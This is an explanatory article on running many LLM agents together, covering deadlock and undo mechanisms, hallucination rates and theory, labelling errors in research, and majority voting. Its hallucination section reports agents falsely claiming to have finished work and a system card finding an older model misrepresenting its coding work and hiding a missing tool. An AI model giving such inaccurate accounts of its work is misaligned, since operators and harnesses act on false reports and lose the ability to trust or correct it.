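Task graphs for agents date back to at least 2024, when *CodeR* described agents that followed a fixed graph to repair reported software faults. According to Yang and colleagues, the agents resolved 22% of the faults with the graph and 10% without it. Cursor moved from locks to planners that hand out tasks.

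How good a graph is depends on how well the planner understands the job. In one CAID run, the manager never assigned a file that much of the library depended on, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run on the same library, the manager assigned the file, and the result passed 34.3%. CAID also gives files with circular dependencies to a single engineer, which is safe but leaves less work to do in parallel.

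Lyu and colleagues try to keep the order without making any agent wait. Their system ranks the agents at launch and lets them all start. If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later one has read, the later agent gets a notice and repairs only the affected part of its work. Notices never go from later agents to earlier ones, so the agents can't keep overturning each other's work.

In the pair of server jobs described earlier, B learned that A had repaired the faulty software and corrected one setting in its trial copy. The two jobs took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other and 63.7 seconds with version checks. Across all ten pairs, the system was 1.4 times as fast as running the jobs in sequence and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of a hundred trials, however, the agent misjudged whether the notice it received mattered.

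### Undoing work that has already taken effect

Cancelling an agent is simple if it has only edited a private file, but if it has booked a hotel, the harness needs a *compensating action*, in this case cancelling the booking. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes an early system that used compensating actions for agents. It recorded how operations depended on one another to work out what to undo and in which order.

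*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails the customer. If the flight reservation fails, the paper's software cancels the other reservations in reverse order. It can't take back an email, so it holds the message until the whole booking is safe. In a test, the software let through all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

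They also made 30% of tool calls fail in a set of customer-service tasks. Their system completed 57% of the tasks without leaving anything half-done, while six other methods completed between 0% and 7%. A simpler method that replays work from saved checkpoints completed 53%, but with only 30 tasks, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

Someone has to write an undo for each tool before the tool runs. To delete a database safely, for example, the tool must first save a copy. Lyu and colleagues had a separate agent build the tools for a set of server-maintenance tasks, and all 12 tools that changed anything came with a working undo. Even with a working undo, other agents or customers may have acted on the change before the harness reverses it.

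### Telling a stuck agent from a slow one

Timeouts and leases both require someone to decide how long to wait. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, gave the same questions to three models and found that the slowest took 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest. On hard mathematics problems this meant about six minutes compared with six seconds. A different model could be slowest in each round, so the operator couldn't solve the problem by removing one. Instead, they cancelled the slow models once enough of the others agreed on an answer. That works when the agents are all answering the same question, but not when each has its own part of a job.

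Mistaken cancellations add up quickly in a fleet. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are stuck, and a timer goes off for all of them and for 5% of the healthy ones. About 50 of the roughly 60 alarms are then false. Restarting all 60 agents is worthwhile only if leaving a stuck agent alone does at least about five times as much harm as restarting a healthy one. If each agent's work is saved regularly, less of it is lost in a mistaken restart.

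Measuring an agent's progress is better than measuring how long it has been silent. The harness can count tests passed or tasks finished, and it can look for repetition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that records every tool call with its exact inputs. If an agent keeps trying to open the same missing file, the software detects this within three repetitions and prompts the user to allow it or stop it. Asking the user is sensible because some repetition is useful, such as checking every minute whether a long test has finished.

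*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a similar check for three identical outputs or file states in a row. That check would miss the two agents that keep switching a file between tabs and spaces, because consecutive versions always differ. Comparing each version with all the earlier ones would catch them. Neither check would catch the two agents that keep halving each other's numbers, since they never produce the same numbers twice.

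A hard limit on steps, tokens, time or money stops even those agents. The guide gives 20 to 50 steps as a typical limit, which is too few for many long jobs (CAID allowed each engineer 80). It also recommends passing a stalled case to someone else instead of letting the agent continue.

Developers can easily put a loop's limit in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit across 47 of them. One program kept calling the model for as long as its responses contained another web search request. The popular frameworks all offer limits, but developers had left them out, set them badly or applied them to a different loop. The scan looked only for faults visible in the code, so it doesn't count agents that stay within their limits and achieve nothing.

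### Rules in software and rules in prompts

A fixed lock order guarantees freedom from deadlock only if software refuses requests that break it. If the order is only written in the prompt, the guarantee depends on every agent obeying. The prompts in DPBench worked well, but nothing would have stopped a philosopher from taking the wrong fork. Yang and colleagues say such prompts offer "limited and brittle guarantees". In CAID, for example, the manager told agents that shared a folder to keep apart, but they still did worse than a single agent on PaperBench.

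Letting agents message each other isn't a guaranteed fix either. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, messages recovered only a small part of the lost performance. The agents usually discussed the right things, but some read their messages too late, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

Voluntary rules can still be useful. In *AgentRoom* (2026), coding agents announce which file they are working on so that others can leave it alone. The main tests found no cases in which edits merged cleanly but didn't work together, compared with 5% to 10% reported for a system that merges edits character by character. Agents could have ignored the announcements, so this is evidence only that they cooperated in those tests.

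Software can also make some deadlocks impossible by controlling how agents call one another. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent sends another a request and sleeps until it gets a reply. The request wakes the second agent and cancels anything it was waiting for. An agent therefore always starts waiting for one that isn't waiting itself, so a circle of waiting agents can't form, whatever the models output.

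Such a guarantee covers only the waits that the software controls. A company could put every file in a strict order, and Dana and Luis's approval queues could still deadlock and stay that way overnight.

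## How often do models hallucinate, and what does that add up to over many prompts?

A fleet that never deadlocks can finish on time and still return false results. The harm a false statement does depends on what kind of statement it is and on who or what acts on it.

### Four kinds of false output

- *False facts* contradict the outside world, such as a wrong birthday.
- *Unsupported claims* don't follow from the document in the prompt.
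- *Invented sources and tool results* include a citation to a paper nobody wrote and the findings of a search that never ran.
- *False reports of work* describe steps that an agent never took.

Developers group hallucinations in different ways. Anthropic uses "input hallucination" for ignoring instructions, making up the contents of files or pretending to have a tool, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

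When a fleet labels documents, unsupported claims matter most, because every answer should come from the page. When agents work unattended on a shared project, false reports and invented tool results are usually worse, because the harness acts on them. If an agent falsely reports that it has moved the customer records, the harness marks the task as done, starts the tasks that depend on it and never retries it. With 1,000 tasks and a 2% rate of false reports, the project would look complete with 20 tasks not done.

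OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes two tests of this behaviour. In coding tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was missing, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products normally include. The ratios are good evidence that Astra is better than Sol, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many false reports to expect from a thousand working agents.

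Newer models invent references much less often than older ones. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by Nature, that retested 20 models on 50 known quirks and found that the newest cited nonexistent papers almost never or not at all. The analysis has not been peer reviewed. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that fabricated references in published papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones. If the error rate falls to a tenth while use grows twentyfold, the number of errors doubles.

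### Why models guess

The best-known explanation of why models state false facts is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper starts with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and shows that this stage produces errors even if every sentence in that text is true.

One explanation for hallucination is that a model can't write only true statements unless it can tell them from false ones. Suppose you have to decide whether the statement "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is true. A model that wrote only true birthdays would have to give true dates a high probability and false dates a low one, so you could use its probabilities to decide. If the probabilities can't separate true dates from false ones, the model will sometimes write false ones.

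To make this precise, let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Build a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random picks from $E$. Count a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that this method gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the probability that the model writes something false satisfies

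$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between how often the model writes statements from the "judged valid" group and how often the training text contains them. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities.

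The bound follows from the two ways the method can fail the test. If the method accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes write it. If the method rejects true statements from the training text, a calibrated model must still write low-probability statements about as often as the text contains them. The valid ones can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

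Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong dates, $|V|/|E|$, is about 0.3%. If the method misjudges 10% of the test cases and $\delta$ is negligible, at least 19.7% of the birthdays the model writes are false.

### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so the date has to be in the model's training data. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of documents, but an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary.

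Kalai and colleagues use a result that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, roughly 20% of later questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared, and a calibrated model will guess the answers. With a billion training examples, the correction terms in their theorem come to about 1 percentage point, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% minus $\delta$.

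A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Developers try to teach this in *post-training*, the stage that turns a model that imitates text into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 1,000 questions where a model's best guess has a 25% chance of being right, a model that always guesses would score about 250 points and make about 750 false statements, while one that always abstains would score nothing.

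"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes discouraging guesses by stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. At $t = 0.9$ the deduction is nine points, so a guess with a 25% chance of success would lose 6.5 points on average, and abstaining is the better choice.

Like the benchmarks, an operator's setup can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This happens when the harness treats "I don't know" as a failed run and retries until the model gives an answer.

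### Objections to the argument

As Kalai and colleagues note, the bound covers only base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated model of text, but no user would mind. People who cite the paper as proof that hallucination is inevitable are therefore misreading it.

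*Innovation* (2026) raises a different problem with Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, which defines a fact as whatever the source documents support. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The 2025 paper, which builds on this framework, partly avoids the problem because it lets $V$ include valid statements that are missing from the training text.

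The result about facts seen once also has little relevance to much of the work fleets do, such as reading contracts. A contract's expiry date is on the page, so a model that misreports it had the information it needed. The general bound still applies to a base model in such cases, but nobody knows the value of $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for contracts, so the bound can't be calculated.

The claim about tests is plausible but less certain than the mathematics, because the evidence for it is a survey of benchmarks. Training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results would provide stronger evidence.

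### Rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search, and may decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

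That denominator makes the published rates easy to misread. The table shows two leading models. Asterisks mark approximate figures calculated from the published scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right answers, % of all questions | 59* | 68 |
| Wrong answers, % of all questions | 5* | 22* |
| Declined or partly answered, % | 37* | 10* |
| Hallucination rate, % | 11 | 69* |

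Fable gets more questions right, but in a batch of 10,000 such questions it would return about 2,200 false answers, compared with fewer than 500 for Carbon. Carbon would leave about 3,700 questions without a full answer. Carbon is safer if nobody checks the answers before they are used, but Fable may be more useful if an expert will check every one.

Most of the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and a perfect score comes from questions it declined to answer. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) is therefore too harsh in taking the score to mean that even the best models are far from reliable. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, lower than Carbon's, although the article's headline calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate.

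A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In a September 2026 edition of its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that rarely attempts to answer.

Models have improved a lot on this test. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it, only three leading models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, and had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy. The gains fit the view that models abstain more when a prominent test stops penalizing them for it, though newer models can also answer more questions correctly.

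But newer versions don't always make fewer errors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

A model's error rate can change in the middle of a project. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. An operator who measured an error rate before such an update would have to measure it again. Model rankings also go out of date quickly. TecAdmin's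 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies in ten days.

### Why one model has several rates

Models hallucinate much less when the answer is in the text they are given. Vectara, a company that sells search software, asks models to summarise a document and counts the summaries that contain claims the document doesn't support. In May 2026, the best model tested made such claims in 1.8% of its summaries, and the small GPT-5.4-nano did so in 3.1%. For a fleet that extracts dates from contracts, these figures are a better guide than AA-Omniscience scores, though contracts may be harder to read than the test documents.

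How often a model abstains matters as much as how often it is wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers the model's performance on ECLeKTic, a set of factual questions in several languages that models answer from memory. The model got 12.1% wrong and replied "unsure" to 55.2%. At most about a third of its answers could have been right, so someone who needs a value in every row would find it far less useful than the 12.1% error rate suggests. On another test, whose questions contain a false assumption, Mythos Preview failed to reject the assumption 20% of the time. A model can know the facts and still fail this test, because it measures whether the model will contradict its user.

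The choice of questions can also raise the measured rate. OpenAI measures Astra's factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. It doesn't say whether search was on or how it scored abstentions, so the test is mainly useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another.

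Finally, the error rate per claim is much lower than the error rate per response. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, 0.8% of claims were wrong, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The gap grows with longer outputs, just as longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose an archive holds 50,000 letters from the 1950s and 50,000 from the 1960s, and exactly 10% of each set are about housing. A model labels all of them with 99.5% accuracy, which leaves 500 wrong labels. The number of letters it labels "housing" depends on where those errors fall:

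| | 1950s | 1960s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 random errors, with misses and false alarms equally likely | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | about 10,000 |
| 500 misses, all in letters from the 1950s | 4,500 | 5,000 | 9,500 |

With random errors, each decade's count is typically off by about 16 letters, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. In the last row, the model doesn't recognise an older phrase such as "taking rooms", so it misses one in ten of the housing letters from the 1950s. The historian would report that interest in housing grew by 11% between the decades, when it didn't grow.

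A standard significance test would make matters worse, because it accounts for chance in which letters the archive holds but assumes that every label is correct. Under that assumption, if the two decades were really the same, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in ten million times.

Labelling ten times as many letters would shrink the typical random error in each decade's count from about 0.3% to 0.1%, but the 1950s count would still be 10% too low. Running the same model again would probably repeat the mistake, since each copy would misread the same phrase. People would have to check a separate random sample of letters from each decade to find it.

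Random errors cancel out in a count only if misses and false alarms are about equally common, which is unlikely for a rare category. If a model sorting 100,000 letters, 10,000 of them about housing, had a 1% chance of mislabeling each one, it would on average miss 100 housing letters and wrongly add 900 others. It would count 10,800 housing letters, which is 8% too high, even though the errors were random and 99% of the labels were correct.

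### Wrong conclusions from labelled data

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's result. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and the model labels and checked whether the conclusions matched.

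GPT-4o, the best model, led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%. The 31% is the average of two error rates. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in another 4%. Random labels led to the wrong conclusion 53% of the time.

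On one task, some combinations of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions half the time despite scoring 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy. On several tasks, the models did worse than they would have if their errors had been random at the same F1 score, as we would expect if the errors were concentrated in one of the groups being compared, like the missed letters from the 1950s.

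Results near the usual cut-off for statistical significance were the least reliable, with false-positive rates close to 70%. The wording of the prompt made little difference on average. But a researcher could deliberately produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, by choosing among the models and a handful of prompts. An operator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the totals look right may do the same without meaning to.

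Baumann and colleagues found false effects in about 10% of cases when they used 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. But 100 labels can reveal only large differences. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label reduced false positives to the intended level, but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was still about 20%.

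The 31% probably overstates the danger for most mass labelling. The study counts any change in statistical significance as a wrong conclusion, even if a small shift in the estimate caused it. It also removes items on which the human labellers disagreed and treats the remaining human labels as correct. An archive building a searchable index, without comparing groups, could tolerate many of the labelling errors.

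The models are old too. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a replication with models from 2026. Better models would probably make fewer mistakes, but accuracy alone may not solve the problem. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion one cut the rate of wrong conclusions only from 37% to 32%.

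## Do more copies correct one another's errors or spread them?

Suppose five copies of a model answer the same yes-or-no question and the harness takes the majority. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three of the five are wrong in about 0.9% of cases:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{5-i}\approx 0.0086 .$$

That is a large improvement for five times the price. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so they are unlikely to fail independently.

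### When copies fail on the same items

In this example, a model gives 10,000 documents a yes-or-no label and gets 10% of them wrong. In the last column below, half of those errors are shared, so every copy mislabels the same 500 documents.

| Votes per document | Wrong labels if errors are independent | Wrong labels if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 280 | 576 |
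| 5 | 86 | 513 |
| 11 | 3 | 500 |

Adding votes removes independent errors but not shared ones, and it makes the shared errors look more trustworthy. If all errors are independent, a unanimous vote of five is wrong about once in 59,000 times. If half are shared, it is wrong about 6.5% of the time, which is not much better than asking one copy. An operator who sends only split votes to a person would miss every shared error.

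Voting can increase the error rate. If an old-fashioned phrase misleads each copy 60% of the time, a majority vote among five copies is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote among eleven is wrong 75% of the time. This can happen even when average accuracy is good, because voting helps only on items where the right answer is the most likely one.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models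 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Both studies predate the models of late 2026, so the 60% figure may have changed.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 13 mixtures of models on a web-research benchmark. When one agent directed the others, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. When the agents debated and voted, mixing models raised scores by 2 points, and most of that gain seems to have come from the stronger model in the mix.

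### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. When asked to write out the whole solution, leading models of mid-2025 usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed on larger stacks.

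Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, by asking for one move at a time. For each move, at least three copies received the current position, the previous move and a procedure to follow, and each replied with the next move and the resulting position. The harness discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format and asked again. It kept collecting replies until one answer led every other by three votes, then passed the winning position to a new set of copies. The moves ran one after another, so only the copies voting on the same move worked in parallel.

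To see why a small lead is enough, suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and every wrong vote names the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer leads by $k$. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains some number $w$ of wrong votes and $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{\,w+k}(1-p)^w$. If we flip every vote, the wrong answer wins instead, and the flipped sequence has probability $p^{\,w}(1-p)^{w+k}$. The flipped sequence is therefore $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the original, whatever $w$ is. Adding up all the sequences, the wrong answer's chance of winning is the same multiple of the right answer's chance. The two chances add up to 1, so

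$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}} .$$

For a task of $s$ steps, we raise this to the power $s$. The table shows a million steps with $p=0.99$:

| Required lead, $k$ | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a flawless million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 |
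| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Requiring a lead of one more vote at each step turns probable failure into near-certain success. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. For a billion steps, a lead of five gives about a 90% chance of success and a lead of six about 99.9%. A lead of three was enough because GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on only about one move in a thousand.

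This is affordable only if the steps are tiny. If each reply had to contain 1,000 moves, each right 99% of the time, hardly any reply would be entirely correct, and voters would rarely agree. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the same job would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

### The errors that voters shared

The formula assumes that votes are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues tested this beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves. No move went wrong in both runs. This is weak evidence of independence. At one error in a thousand, independent runs would produce only 0.01 double errors on average, and the trial would probably have found none even if double errors were fifty times as common.

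The full run was large enough to reveal correlated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more when the harness accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose to around 10%. In one long reply, the model wrongly treated a disk with another on top of it as movable. It then found three legal moves, although according to the instructions there should have been only one, and kept reasoning about the contradiction until it reached the length limit. Discarding such long replies hardly changed the average error rate, because they were so rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong.

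One move took 18 votes. The model received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top, and on this move some copies read the wrong end of one list and mistook disk 14 for the top disk. They moved disk 13 onto that peg, although disk 2 was on top. The wrong votes agreed on the move, but some put disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. The harness counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win. Nobody could explain why this position confused the model more than others. If the copies had been more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, no value of $k$ would have saved the run.

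Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each voter, so that copies don't all start from the same confusing text. Raising the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, also makes replies differ, but it doesn't correct a misreading that most copies share. Their experiment used a temperature of zero for the first vote and 0.1 for the others.

### Why the puzzle is a favourable case

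The prompt gave the copies two rules, so they never had to plan. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, they were to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, they were to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would have solved the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a long procedure reliably.

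The puzzle's position also fits in three short lists, so a new copy needs no history. Two answers are either identical or different, so votes are trivial to count. The right move is known in advance, so the experimenters could measure the error rate before choosing a model and a vote lead.

Most of these advantages disappear when agents write software. Two good versions of a function rarely match character for character, so the harness would need tests or another model to decide which answers count as the same. The state of a large codebase doesn't fit in a prompt, and nobody can list the steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues began to address the problem of unknown steps by having agents vote on how to break multiplication problems into parts. The agents scored 100% on pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers. These results are encouraging, but a multiplication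 problem has only one right answer, so software can compare the agents' answers exactly.

Voting suits the archive's labelling job much better because a label is short, the whole document usually fits in the prompt, and the harness can count matching answers. The main obstacle is still that copies can misread a document in the same way.

### When copies read one another's work

The voters in the puzzle never saw each other's answers, but agents on a shared project read each other's work. Suppose an agent writes in the project notes that a payments file stores prices in euros, when it actually stores them in cents. Five other agents read the note and then vote on how to fix a billing fault. All five may make the same mistake, even if each would have got the units right by opening the file.

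Reading earlier work also gives an agent a chance to correct it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, along 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three. Each agent read the question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote a new answer. Software split the answers into single claims and scored them using reference facts and a model's judgment. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), but they aren't the percentage of false claims.

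Errors mostly shrank along the chains of agents. In the longer chains, the average score (lower is better) fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third, and in the shorter ones it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, the second agent corrected or weakened the claim in 54.6% of cases and made it worse in 7.3%.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the models in these chains always appeared in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. This order follows from the published averages, in which GPT-5.3's score exactly matches the first agents' average and Llama's score over the whole study matches the third agents' score of 0.272. Llama may simply write answers that do well on this measure, whatever earlier answers it is given. Revision does seem to help somewhat by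 itself, since a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single unrevised answer.

Jamshidi and colleagues measured factual accuracy separately and found that it fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. In 15.2% of cases, the next agent dropped a claim or made a correct one wrong. A later answer can therefore contain fewer unsupported claims but be slightly less accurate.

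A reviewer that spoils even a small share of correct claims can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a reviewer corrects half the wrong claims it sees and spoils 2% of the right ones. If 10% of claims start out wrong, 6.8% are wrong after one review and 5.3% after two. Further reviews can't bring the rate below about 3.8%, where each review spoils as many claims as it corrects. If only 1% of claims start out wrong, a single review raises the rate to about 2.5%. Reviewers that share a blind spot would do worse, since the second would miss the same errors as the first.

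### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

People who argue that teams of agents multiply errors often cite two figures from Kim and colleagues, 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. The researchers compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial research, software repair and planning in a crafting game. They used nine models, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same total budget.

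In *independent* teams, the agents never communicate, and software joins their outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote. These teams therefore provide no evidence about voting. In *centralized* teams, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results before combining them.

Kim and colleagues measure error amplification in two ways:

- *Task-level amplification* is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. It came to about 1.1 to 1.3.
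- *Trace-level amplification* is an estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, with a single agent set at 1.

Single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average, independent teams on 63% and centralized teams on 54%. The 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of failed tasks, because even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often as a single agent.

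It isn't clear what the trace-level number means. Kim and colleagues define it in terms of coordination failures, yet they record no such failures in independent teams, which have nothing to coordinate. The number also had no significant effect of its own in their statistical model of what predicts success. The failure rates are much better evidence for an operator deciding whether to use a team.

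Teams in which agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. But the teams that checked finished about as many tasks as single agents, probably because they used so much of their budget on messages. A centralized team needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

These averages combine very different results from different tasks. Centralized teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63% in financial research, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. They lowered it from 57% to 28% in the crafting game, where each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the third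 had anything useful to do.

Teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of coordination. Reviewers that introduce errors into correct work would produce a similar pattern, because when the first attempt is usually right, they have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil.

Most of the teams had no more than four agents, and the largest had nine. With a fixed token budget, adding agents also leaves each one fewer tokens for its own work. An operator who can pay for more tokens doesn't face that limit, so these results don't show what would happen with hundreds of agents.

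### Do stronger models defer to an early mistake?

Better models may spread errors more, because they write more persuasively and readers of their work may stop objecting. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that this already happens. They gave 5,760 invented loan applications to chains of four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and the earlier agents' decisions before making its own, and the last agent's decision was final.

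Agents running on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Agents running on models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that agents on the larger models stick with whatever the first agent decides.

They never define what counts as correcting an error. Their evidence doesn't establish that agents defer to one another, because agents also agree more often when they are better at the task. Showing deference would require comparing each agent's decision in the chain with the one it makes without seeing the others' decisions.

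Bajaj and colleagues also tested the order of the agents, with more mixed results. The small model approved from 36% to 95% of the same applications, depending on the order of the four agents, while Llama 3.1 70B approved from 72% to 93%. The order therefore mattered less with the larger model, although Bajaj and colleagues write that its effect persists or grows with model size. Even so, a difference of almost 22 percentage points means that at least 1,200 applicants got a different answer because of the order. When an earlier agent used a phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers refused 23% more applications than when the same data came in neutral language.

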